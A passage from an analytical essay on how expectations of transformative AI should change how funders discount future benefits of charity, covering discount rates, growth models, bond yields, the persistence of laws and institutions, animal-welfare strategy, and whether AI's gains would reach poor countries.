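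In a comment on the post, Michael St Jules objected that AI's effects could take years to reach the poorest countries. Delaney, who had in mind a world that moves quickly either to collapse or to growth of at least 20% a year, agreed that this weakened the conclusion. Another commenter thought the delay would be too short to matter much, but on a ten-year median with v = 0, a further ten years before AI changes life where the beneficiaries live doubles what remains of the project in years 16 to 55, from 14% to 28%. St Jules also pointed out that AI could make a saved life longer and better, which is one reason to discount saved lives differently from income. Raising GiveWell's 1.4% figure for temporal uncertainty wouldn't account for that difference, because GiveWell applies it to health benefits as well.

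Kokotajlo asked GiveWell what would change if a donor used a discount rate of about 10% or cared only about the next five years. GiveWell answered that its 4% rate applied to future earnings, and that a 10% rate would lower its estimates for all four of its top charities, though it didn't expect the list to change. Those charities distribute nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and incentives for vaccination, so much of their estimated value comes from preventing deaths, but deworming would look worse at the higher rate.

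Delaney had also proposed that GiveWell use a probability distribution over discount rates instead of a single rate, as Weitzman's result implies it should. The reviewers at Rethink Priorities thought the point valid but left it out of their 2023 review because they and GiveWell considered it out of scope. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) assessed that review in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. They agreed that GiveWell shouldn't discount benefits merely for being later, but criticised GiveWell's 4% rate on proportional increases in income. That dispute is mostly about how to allow for economic growth.

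Coefficient Giving, GiveWell's largest funder, is spending its global health money faster, partly because of AI. The main reason is that it expects other donors to give much more in future, but its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives the prospect of transformative AI as a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that there is less need for such giving later. In the formula, this means v is below 1 for money spent on global health after AI arrives.

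### The Cross-Cause Fund's 40%

Taking a single percentage off the value of every project is simpler than applying a yearly risk. Rethink Priorities (2026) did this when it launched the Cross-Cause Fund in May. The fund pools donations and divides them among other funds working on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and its first round of grants totalled a little over $700,000. It sets the split using a mathematical model that scores each recipient fund under fourteen *worldviews*, which are sets of assumptions about matters such as how much animals count and how much risk to accept.

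According to the launch announcement, under a worldview with an X% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, every fund that doesn't work on AI risk loses X% of its score. One reader, doubtful about giving 46% of the money to animal welfare, asked whether the discount covered only extinction or also the chance that AI would make today's charities irrelevant. Rethink Priorities replied that the figure was 40%, which seemed large enough to cover both. A team member chose it after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI laboratories, and then using personal judgement. The team member called it an approximation, not based on a rigorous model, and hoped to replace it with a formal survey or expert panel.

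The reader could set a higher discount, but Rethink Priorities said that even a 90% discount wouldn't move much more money to AI work. Total spending on catastrophic risks would fall slightly, probably because the discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities attributed the small change to how attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the methods for combining worldviews interact.

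The scores in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, a walkthrough with simplified worldviews, help explain this. Under a worldview that includes future generations and is not averse to risk, the biosecurity fund scores 1.12 × 10^31 and the AI fund 1.10 × 10^30, before any discount for AI's arrival. A 90% discount would reduce the biosecurity score to 1.12 × 10^30, which is still slightly above the AI fund's, so the first grant would still go to biosecurity, though AI would get some of the later ones as returns diminished. Another worldview leaves out the most optimistic 2.5% of simulated outcomes, which contain nearly all the AI fund's estimated benefit, so the AI fund's score is negative. Under this worldview the money goes to GiveWell's fund, which scores 19,796 and would still score about 1,980 after a 90% cut. Several of the methods for combining worldviews assign each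 one a share of the budget, and under those methods this worldview's share would still go to GiveWell's fund.

The example also shows that a uniform cut can't change the ranking of the projects it applies to. If nets and worm treatment are tied, a 40% discount on both leaves them tied. The discount therefore affects only the comparison between AI work and everything else, and doesn't help a funder choosing among global health projects see which ones would lose the most value to AI's arrival. With a ten-year median, 40% is about right for the project with benefits in years 16 to 55 if v is a little over 0.5. It is far too high for benefits in years 1 to 3, which keep at least 87% of their value even if v is zero. A 40% discount on those benefits would require a median of about two and a half years.

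Rethink Priorities acknowledged much of this in the same exchange. The team member suspected that refining the 40% figure would matter less than distinguishing projects that become less effective from projects that become less likely to work at all, with separate treatment for different causes and periods. The fund's later *Methodology* partly does this by giving each fund its own AI multiplier and handling extinction separately. A multiplier can be above 1 if AI is likely to make a fund's work more valuable, for instance by speeding up research, so it works much like v. The model also divides benefits into six periods, the first covering years 0 to 4 and the last everything beyond 500 years. A worldview can reduce the weight of each period separately, so a user could build a timeline into those weights. But each fund has only one multiplier, and GiveWell's fund pays both for programmes that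 prevent deaths next year and for programmes whose main benefits come decades later.

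## How expected growth changes the value of later benefits

So far, the funder has had to guess the retained value v. Part of it can be calculated, because AI could reduce the value of a later benefit by making the recipients rich. An extra dollar that helps a family living on $2 a day a lot would hardly matter to the same family on $77 a day.

### The Ramsey formula

Economists allow for this with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

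discount rate = δ + η × g

- δ is pure time preference, the discount for lateness alone. Stern's 0.1% for the chance of extinction belongs here.
- g is the yearly growth of the recipients' income (strictly, of what they consume).
- η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as income rises. At η = 1, doubling a person's income halves what an extra dollar is worth to them. At η = 1.5, doubling it cuts the dollar's worth to 35 cents.

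At η = 1, the 1.7 points that GiveWell includes for rising incomes correspond to growth of 1.7% a year. The table shows what an extra dollar received in twenty years is worth compared with a dollar today, with δ set to zero. (The formula is slightly inaccurate at high growth rates, so these figures use (1 + g)^(−η × 20).)

| Recipients' growth | Income after 20 years | Worth at η = 1 | Worth at η = 1.5 |
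|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 times | 67 cents | 55 cents |
| 5% | 2.7 times | 38 cents | 23 cents |
| 20% | 38 times | 2.6 cents | 0.4 cents |

Moving from 2% to 20% growth removes 96% of the dollar's later value at η = 1, and over 99% at η = 1.5.

But this applies to a fixed sum of money. If a treatment raises earnings by a fixed percentage, the dollar gain grows with earnings. Someone with 38 times the income gets 38 times as many extra dollars, each worth a thirty-eighth as much at η = 1, so growth doesn't change the value of the gain. At η = 1.5, a percentage gain keeps 82% of its value after twenty years of 2% growth, but only 16% after twenty years of 20% growth. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues objected to GiveWell's discount on *proportional* increases in income, and the distinction matters because a growth term that is right for fixed sums can be far too large for percentage gains.

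The value of a later benefit depends on how much the recipients' own incomes grow. If world output grows by 20% a year but incomes in a farming district of Malawi grow by 2%, an extra dollar there in twenty years is still worth 67 cents. If AI made the district poorer by 2% a year, the dollar would be worth about $1.50. A funder who is unsure whether poor countries would share in the growth shouldn't use an average growth rate. Suppose the district has even odds of 2% and 20% growth. The dollar is then worth 35 cents on average, nearly all of it from the case where people stay poor. Using the average growth rate of 11% gives only 12 cents.

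### Counting AI's arrival once

The same reasoning gives a formula for v. If AI's arrival raises the recipients' growth from g₀ to g₁, a fixed sum that they receive s years after the arrival retains

v = ((1 + g₀) ÷ (1 + g₁))^(η × s)

If growth is 2% a year before AI arrives and 20% after, and η = 1, then v is 44% five years after arrival, 20% after ten years and 4% after twenty. Treating v as constant, as the last section did, is therefore a simplification. If AI's main effect is to make people rich, benefits keep much of their value soon after it arrives but little of it decades later.

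It is easy to count the arrival twice here, once as a hazard and once as growth. Say a family will receive $100 in twenty years, AI has a ten-year median with a constant hazard, and its arrival raises the family's growth from 2% to 20%. An analyst might discount at 2% for ten years and at 20% for the next ten, then multiply by the 25% chance that AI still hasn't arrived in year twenty. That gives $3.31. But the 25% refers to futures without AI, and in those futures there is no 20% growth. Going through the possible arrival years one at a time gives about $28, of which $17 comes from the futures where AI hasn't arrived. (Dropping the 25% but keeping the single arrival date gives $13, which is still too low, because it ignores the chance that AI comes late.)

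A safe way to avoid this is to include extinction in the hazard term, with v set to zero, and to include enrichment in the growth term only for the years after AI arrives.

### Output and wages in growth models

*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) reviews models that bear on whether 20% growth is a serious possibility. Industrialised countries have long had fairly steady growth in output per person and a steady *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, but AI could end either pattern. In one group of models, machines take over the work of producing goods, including more machines, which typically speeds up growth and lowers the labour share. In the other group, AI also produces new knowledge, and growth speeds up further.

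In the first group, a lot depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain that when this elasticity is at or below 1, machines still need workers alongside them, so each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and long-run growth requires better technology. Past some threshold above 1, adding machines is enough to keep the economy growing. Because computers can multiply faster than people, Growiec and Prettner expect growth under full automation to rise towards the growth rate of computing hardware, historically 20% to 30% a year. They assume that energy and other inputs don't run short.

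In their account, people keep their jobs only while they cost less than the machines, and the machines eventually become cheaper. A worker who owns no shares and gets no transfers could therefore become poorer while average income rises sharply, in which case g would be negative for that worker.

Many economists expect much less growth. Daron Acemoglu and others model AI as taking over tasks gradually. The gain in output is then roughly the share of the economy's costs that AI affects, multiplied by the saving on those costs. In a made-up example, a 30% saving on a fifth of all costs raises output by about 6%, or 0.6% a year over a decade. Growiec and Prettner reply that this calculation fails once AI also does research, or can do all human cognitive work. Sceptics can respond that a few essential tasks AI can't do may be bottlenecks for everything else.

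*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a survey that asked European economists how AI would affect global growth over the next decade. About 64% chose an increase to 4–6% a year, though many commented that they expected less, and 36% expected no change. The answers date from 2023, before most of the progress that surprised forecasters. But even 5% growth would reduce the value of a dollar received in twenty years from 67 cents to 38.

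### Interest rates as a forecast

Long-term interest rates might reflect what investors expect about long-run growth, because investors lose money if they are wrong. Chow and colleagues argue that the real interest rate, which is the rate minus expected inflation, should rise sharply if markets expect transformative AI. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to be dead. In both cases, fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers have to pay more.

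The Ramsey formula also predicts market interest rates. With η = 1 and δ = 1%, growth of 1% implies a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the paper's definition of aligned transformative AI, implies 31%. Extinction risk raises δ, so a hazard of 6.7% a year would add about seven percentage points to the rate if all of it were extinction risk. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction risk would lower them while expected growth might raise them.

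Earlier studies had found only a weak link between growth and real rates, or even a negative one. Chow and colleagues think this was partly due to poor measurement, because many researchers had estimated expected inflation from past inflation. They instead used inflation-linked bonds, which pay a rate on top of whatever inflation turns out to be. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on these bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. They call this result only suggestive because the periods overlap. They also compared real rates directly with expected growth, using professional forecasts from 89 countries and subtracting default risk, and report that the two rise together. All of this evidence comes from ordinary variation in growth, not from economies growing at anything like 30%.

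The paper discusses several objections. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, lowering rates. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that enriches everyone gives nobody a reason to save less. New goods could have a similar effect by giving the rich something worth buying, and *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. The last two objections apply only to the growth half of the argument, because the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

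Inequality may be a bigger problem for the theory. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model with different kinds of households, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models people who save to secure a share of AI wealth, and finds that rates rise well before AI arrives. Theorists therefore disagree even on whether interest rates would rise or fall.

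### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond investors respond to news about AI. The 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

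They then split the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting site. The site's median date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the other 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the first group. When yields were measured within fifteen trading days either side of a release, randomly chosen dates would produce a result that strong less than 1% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. A wider window and a second statistical test gave weaker results, and dropping two or three particular dates can make the effect insignificant.

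If Chow and colleagues are right about the mechanism, this is the wrong direction. In the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange if faster AI progress did either. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, though the data can't show which is right. One is that AI could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Another is that AI's gains could go to people who own risky assets while the people who set bond prices expect to have less, which would make an extra dollar later worth more to the bond buyers than they had thought.

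*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI's overall effect on interest rates could look small because these two effects partly cancel.

### Real rates in late 2026

Real interest rates have risen a lot over the past year. The ten-year inflation-linked US Treasury bond sold at a real yield of 1.84% in November 2025 (US Treasury, *Treasury Auction Results*, 2025), and the ten-year real yield was 2.95% by early December 2026 (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The thirty-year real rate rose from 1.6% in May 2023 to more than 3% in August 2026, near its highest since 2008 (the Chinese financial site 金融界, *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率*, 2026).

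AI is probably part of the reason long-term yields have risen, but expected growth is only one way it could raise them. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises rates whether or not AI transforms the economy. Analysts at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They think inflation and government deficits matter more. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, also blames deficits, because yields barely moved in early November when AI shares fell on fears of tighter rules for data centres. That counts against the borrowing explanation more than the growth one, since investors could worry about data-centre permits without changing their expectations for the economy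 in 2045.

How much can a rate of 3% rule out? Less than the 31% figure suggests. A bond's price is an average over possible futures, and as in Weitzman's result the slow ones dominate, because a bond is worth almost nothing to its owner after explosive growth. Starting from Chow and colleagues' normal case of 1% growth and a 2% real rate, here is where the thirty-year rate should stand if investors think 30% growth might begin in ten years:

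| Chance of 30% growth from year ten | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 20.5% |

A thirty-year rate slightly above 3% is thus hard to reconcile with near-certainty about explosive growth, but it fits either a one-in-four chance or no chance at all and a large budget deficit. The ten-year rate is a better test of short timelines. A 50% chance of 30% growth starting in five years should put it at about 6.6%, more than twice the actual figure. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin said that markets don't seem confident that 30% growth will come soon, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

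Some people have drawn much stronger conclusions from low rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years", but a one-year rate depends mainly on what people expect over that year. Markets can also be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish acknowledged in the forum post that preceded their paper that low rates might mean investors were badly underestimating AI, as most forecasters later turned out to have done.

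These rates are also of limited use to a funder of deworming because they reflect the prospects of people who buy American government bonds. High real rates may be a reason to invest the money and give later, but they are very weak evidence of what a child in Malawi will earn in 2046.

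## Which investments last through an AI transition

An extra $20 a year matters less to a child who grows up rich, but the growth formula leaves out the possibility that the child never gets the $20. The benefit of the worm treatment depends on the child staying alive and healthy enough to earn more. Other investments depend on a law, an organisation, a skill, a machine, a body of knowledge or a public attitude, and AI could affect each of these very differently.

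A rough way to estimate retained value is to multiply the chance that people survive by how much the carrier then delivers, relative to the plan. The table shows these estimates for eight investments. The low figures assume a 50% chance of extinction and a bad outcome for the carrier, and the high figures assume a 5% chance and a good outcome. For example, the competition regulator achieves a tenth of what its founders hoped in the bad outcome (50% × 10% = 5%) and three times what they hoped in the good one (95% × 300% = 285%). All the ranges are illustrative guesses, and none of them includes lock-in.

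| Investment | Carrier | Payoff time | What could erase it | What could amplify it | Retained value (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a child for worms | The child's health and earning power | 10–50 years | Wages disappear, or incomes rise so far that extra pay hardly matters | Little, perhaps longer working lives | 5–95% |
| Solar farm | The panels | 1–30 years | Much cheaper power | AI's demand for electricity | 10–120% |
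| Training a scientist | One person's skill | 5–40 years | AI does the research better | A shortage of people who can direct AI research | 5–140% |
| Field data on wild animals | A published dataset | 10–50 years | AI collects better data cheaply | AI puts the old data to new uses | 5–190% |
| Cage-free egg pledge | A company's promise | 1–40 years | The company or egg farming disappears | Cheap monitoring of farms | 0–75% |
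| Law passed by referendum | The statute | 1–100 years or more | A new regime, or the end of the activity it governs | Cheap enforcement | 5–190% |
| Competition regulator | Trained staff and legal powers | 2–50 years | Companies outpace or bypass it | Far more wealth depends on its decisions | 5–285% |
| Public concern for animals | People's attitudes | 10–50 years | Whoever holds power ignores the public | People ask AI systems to respect it | 5–475% |

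The low ends are all close to zero, because a bad enough transition would ruin almost any investment. The high ends differ much more because, if the transition goes well, the worm treatment will still do only roughly what the donor planned, while a regulator or a change in attitudes could do several times as much.

### Would AI solve the problem anyway?

A carrier can come through intact and still deliver nothing useful, if AI has solved the problem some other way in the meantime. In their 2025 essay, Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities propose a test for how likely that is. It consists of four questions:

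- **How many things have to go right?** They list innovation, economics, law and politics, and culture. The more of these a solution needs, and the more independent they are, the less likely AI is to provide it alone. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of producing the necessary invention and a 50% chance of overcoming each of the other three obstacles. If the chances are independent, AI solves the whole problem only 11% of the time.
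- **Is AI good at those things?** They are most confident about innovation, fairly confident about economics, and unsure about culture and politics.
- **Do opponents gain from AI too?** Nobody lobbies for malaria, so AI mostly helps the people fighting it. Meat companies, on the other hand, can use AI to make factory farms more profitable while their critics use it to develop substitutes.
- **When does the benefit come?** A project that pays off before AI changes much is safe from replacement. One that pays off in fifty years usually isn't, unless it also influences how the transition goes.

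The answers to the first three questions are favorable for malaria, so AI will probably solve it eventually. HIV looks similar except for the politics. Clatterbuck and a co-author cite an estimate that the recent loss of American support for treatment will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

The test's weak point is its assumption that the obstacles are independent. If AI makes people much richer, they could afford to pay for better treatment of animals. If it makes meat substitutes far cheaper than meat, eating habits might change, and then laws. One advance could therefore remove several obstacles at once, in which case the 11% would be much too low.

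Even if AI can't solve a problem, today's work on it may not last, as with the egg pledge in the table.

### How long laws last

The case for building institutions starts from the idea that they outlast almost everything else, and there is good evidence of this for laws. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, tracked more than 800 state policies that American voters have accepted or rejected since 1900 in referendums where the vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. The outcome of such a close vote is nearly random, so the policies that just passed should otherwise resemble the ones that just failed, and any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the vote.

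Just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades. Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time it is in force. Charities that campaign for new laws typically assume that it adds about five years.

The explanation that best fits the data is that interest in an issue peaks around the vote and then fades, so nobody gets round to repealing what passed or reviving what failed. Policies that keep attracting interest are less persistent. In an AI transition, a lobby with AI agents could keep track of every law that costs it money, and laws that survived through neglect might then be repealed.

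Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy was still in force rather than whether it still did any good, and acknowledges that transformative AI could make the second question the important one. If AI is equally likely to arrive in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and the median arrival is ten years away, the expected wait is about 14 years. Throughout that time, passing a law raises the chance that it is in force by at least about 40 percentage points, which adds between 6 and 14 expected years of the law. If the law is worth nothing after AI arrives, the charities' guess of five years was reasonable. If it keeps half its value, the 100 extra years are worth about 55 years at full value.

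Close elections have lasting effects too. *Long-term consequences of election results* reports that when an American district happens to elect one party's candidate, it is more likely than not to have a representative from that party ten years later. For the US Senate and the lower houses of state legislatures, this is still true after thirty years.

Claims that institutions have effects over several centuries have weaker evidence behind them. Economists have linked modern poverty in parts of Peru to the *mita*, a colonial system of forced labour, and the quality of modern governments to how many European settlers died in each colony. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, re-examined 30 such studies. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so 250 towns might contain only as much information as a handful of unrelated ones. To show how this affects results, they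 generated pairs of independent random maps and ran the usual regression on each pair. A t-statistic above 2, which normally counts as significant, should occur in about 5% of pairs, but it occurred in 38%, and 8% of pairs had a t-statistic above 4.

After Conley and Kelly corrected for this, only two of the 30 studies were significant at the 5% level. The probability of getting a result as strong as the *mita* one by chance rose from 0.1% to 19%, and for settler deaths it rose from under 0.1% to 34%. Conley and Kelly conclude only that the data can't show whether the effects are real. In *Persistence*, a survey of the same literature, Voth questions the critics' methods and concludes that persistence is real, but accepts that misattribution and selective reporting are common.

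This criticism applies much less to the referendum study, because it compares close votes instead of places. But the American states kept the same basic system of government throughout the period, so the study is weak evidence about a transition that replaces the legislature.

### Lock-in as a route to lasting effect

AI could also make institutions last far longer than any have so far. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, and later Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), describe how this might work:

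1. A dominant government builds an aligned AI whose goal is to enforce a particular constitution, and stores copies in many places so that no accident can destroy them all.
2. It also designs every military and police AI to obey that constitution, so that nobody can overthrow it by force.
3. The enforcing AI learns new things over time, and its goals might drift. To check for this, the government reloads the original version and asks for its judgement, as if the Supreme Court could consult James Madison.

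Old age, rebellion, foreign conquest and new technology have ended or changed most earlier regimes. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a sufficiently powerful AI-based institution could withstand all of these for millions of years. They don't predict that anyone will build such an institution, which would require solving the alignment problem. Two countries could secure a treaty in a similar way, provided each could verify that the other's AI systems would obey it.

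The process could begin before the technology is ready. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Forethought's essay suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to have achieved something like this. If the United States builds superintelligence first and founds AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, some of the framers' values could last almost indefinitely.

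Even a small chance of lock-in can account for most of an investment's estimated retained value. Suppose a constitutional reform has an 80% chance of having no lasting effect, a 19% chance of surviving as planned, and a 1% chance of lock-in that makes it worth 100 times as much. Its retained value is 19% + 100% = 119%, and the 100% comes from the 1% chance of lock-in. But if lock-in is just as likely to be equally harmful, the gains and losses cancel, leaving 19%.

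People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which reforms have predictable effects. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, think we can influence which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in, and that doing so is a serious alternative to preventing extinction. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, are far more sceptical. They advise animal advocates to count effects after the transition as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to persist. That seems the better default for most projects, because someone can imagine a route to lock-in for almost any reform. Constitutions and treaties on military AI are more plausible exceptions than packaging rules for eggs.

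### Courts and regulators when change is fast

Most people who build institutions want courts, regulators and treaties that work during the transition, not ones that last a million years. During the transition there may be more disputes, more concentrated wealth and less time to correct mistakes. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, argues that AI's benefits will spread widely only with competition policy and more adaptable political institutions, and that without them the growth take-off may not happen. If so, AI makes the regulator in the table more valuable. The Centre for Future Generations says in *The closing window for AI governance* that governments need technical experts throughout their institutions, procedures that can change quickly, and forecasts with specific numbers.

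The usual objection is that institutions move too slowly. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a 2026 case in which the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. *Noema* presents this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than governments can handle. The order was crude, but it suggests that a government can still stop a leading AI company in less than a day.

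Institutions could also lose their role altogether. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) build on the idea that freedom survives only in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could give officials so much power to watch and control people that the state becomes despotic, or it could make private groups so capable that the state loses its legitimacy and they bypass it. A donor who strengthens the state guards against the second danger but may worsen the first. Independent courts are a safer choice than a powerful new agency because they limit officials as well as companies.

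Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, warns that if human-level AI disrupts political institutions when companies first deploy it, those institutions won't be ready for whatever comes next. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* lists support for junior politicians among the strategies that are most valuable if timelines are long. If the median estimate for AI's arrival is ten years away, an agency that takes ten years to build has only an even chance of being ready in time. Hiring engineers for an existing regulator might take two years, which would raise that chance to 87%. This favours improving existing institutions over founding new ones, even if the new ones would be better designed.

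### Shrimp stunning and wild-animal science

Animal advocates face a similar but less political choice between quick and slow work. Electrical stunning makes farmed shrimp unconscious before slaughter. Once a farm has installed the equipment, the shrimp in every later harvest benefit, so the payoff comes within a few years. Wild Animal Initiative is trying to build a science of how wild animals fare and what would help them. Researchers have to establish the field, find something that works and persuade governments to use it, which could take decades.

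One advocate concluded in a 2026 forum post that AI makes quick projects more attractive relative to slow ones by a factor of perhaps three or four, which isn't enough to rule out every slow project. The post also argues that a slow project with over five times the expected value is still the better choice, because few people put the chance of an ordinary world in ten years below 10%. But if the slow project is worthless in a transformed world, a 10% chance requires ten times the value, and five times is enough only if the chance is at least 20%.

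The hazard formula also gives a factor of about three or four if v is between roughly 10% and 20%. With a ten-year median and an ordinary discount rate of 2.6%, benefits in years 1 to 3 then keep three to four times as large a share of their present value as benefits in years 16 to 55. If v is 50%, the shares are 94% and 57%, a factor of 1.6. If v is zero, they are 87% and 14%, a factor of about 6.

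AI is also only one of the things that can go wrong over fifteen years. Wild-animal science needs steady funding, stable politics and governments that still care about the environment. If five such conditions each have a 98% chance of holding in any given year, the chance that all of them hold for fifteen years is only 22%. The AI hazard reduces this to 8%. The slow project was already unlikely to succeed, and a funder who was willing to accept those odds before considering AI may reasonably accept somewhat worse ones.

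Even a welfare campaign that starts helping animals soon can owe much of its estimated value to later decades, so an AI transition could reduce that value too. In an estimate for the charity Anima International in Poland, companies' animal-welfare commitments stayed relevant for a median of 37 years. When Lizka and West tried a rough alternative that allowed for AI, the median fell to 9 years.

One reason not to abandon the slow work entirely is *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. If Wild Animal Initiative closes, the field might disappear with it. The advocate thinks this would be a serious loss even if the field's methods have only a 10% chance of still being relevant over the next twenty years. A small grant might prevent that loss, though the advocate worries that this argument counts the same benefit twice.

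The other reason is that wild animals may still need help when farm animals no longer do. Lizka and West expect farm animals to lose their economic role, as oxen did to tractors and messenger pigeons did to the telegraph. People would then keep animals mainly out of sentiment, and sentiment tends to protect nature. If that is right, AI could end the problem that shrimp stunning addresses but not the one that wild-animal science addresses. The advocate is less persuaded because it is hard to know in advance what would help in such a world. The whole argument for keeping some slow work also assumes that AI is less than 90% likely to change everything relevant to animals within twenty years.

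### Work that reaches across the transition

A few projects might have effects that continue after an AI transition. Lizka and West call these "levers that reach across the paradigm shift". Such a project has to influence something that is still undecided, that will last once it is settled, and that is predictably good or bad.

Their best example is American farm law, which instructs the US Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products. This keeps animal farming profitable even when demand is weak. If AI systems enforced such a rule after the transition, factory farms could keep running even if nobody wanted the meat. Preventing this could spare an enormous number of animals, and parts of American law are more likely than most things to survive the transition. But Lizka and West spent only about two days on their review and did not find a specific campaign to recommend.

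Advocates could also try to influence the values of AI systems directly, for instance by persuading companies to write "sentient beings" instead of "humans" in the documents that guide training. The change could outlast current models if companies reuse the documents for later models, or if today's models generate the training data for later ones. It would be lost if training methods changed completely. *A list of feasible transformative AI x animals interventions* says that this kind of work could fail because future AI may not retain the values, or because the values may favour the wrong animals.

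## Would the gains from AI reach the world's poor?

A farmer in Malawi could live through an AI boom without getting any richer. AI would then do little to reduce the value of projects that raise the farmer's income, because an extra dollar would matter about as much as it does now. People who expect AI to end poverty assume that the wealth will somehow spread from the companies that own the data centres to people like this farmer.

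Large institutions disagree about how likely the gains from AI are to reach the world's poor. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take developing countries a century. The press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), says this depends on governments moving quickly to improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* warns that AI could instead widen the gap between countries, as the industrial revolution did two centuries ago.

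### Cheaper goods, medicines and AI services

AI could lower the price of things the farmer already buys, such as fertiliser or a solar lamp, if manufacturers pass on their savings. But the goods would still have to reach Malawi, and landlocked countries like Malawi pay heavily for transport (Rethink Priorities, *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?*, 2026). If transport makes up half the price of a bag of fertiliser, halving the factory price makes the bag only 25% cheaper.

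Medicines are light to transport, and one discovery can help everyone who has the disease. The main obstacle is that companies develop drugs for people who can pay. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the global disease burden but less than 1% of research spending, according to Rethink Priorities, which expects AI drug discovery to have the same bias unless someone pays to correct it. Even so, if AI made a drug ten times cheaper to develop, a donor's research budget would go ten times as far. But somebody would still have to test the drug, approve it and get it to a village clinic.

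AI services could reach the farmer faster than either. The World Bank has high hopes for "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. The cost of running a model about as good as the 2022 version of ChatGPT fell by more than 99% in two years, as Kudymowa notes in *What does AI progress mean for health systems in low- and middle-income countries?* Simple information can be valuable to farmers. Weather forecasts sent by text message have raised yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66%, though that was the best result and not a typical one.

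So far, few of the poorest people use AI. UNDP estimates that around 5% of people use it in many low-income countries, compared with two-thirds in some rich ones. Nearly 70% of the world's AI users live in developing countries, but that category includes middle-income countries such as India and Brazil as well as low-income ones such as Malawi.

In health care, Kudymowa expects AI to help most where the problem is missing information or poor coordination, for example by reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis or tracking medicine stocks. It can't make up for a shortage of nurses or drugs, so faster diagnosis may just leave more patients waiting for treatment. If a clinic that can treat 100 patients a month starts using AI screening and finds 150, 50 of them will be diagnosed but not treated. This assessment covers only the next two to five years, and more capable AI might eventually help with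 the shortages too.

M-Pesa, Kenya's system for sending money by phone, is the usual example of a poor country skipping a stage of development, in this case bank branches. Rethink Priorities finds that it reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but sees much weaker evidence that it made the whole economy more productive. Cheap AI services may turn out similarly, leaving the farmer better off but still poor enough for an extra dollar to matter.

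### Growth at home

For AI to make the farmer much richer, it probably has to raise productivity in Malawi itself. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated how much it would do so in different parts of the world. They gave each region a boost to productivity that depends on three things:

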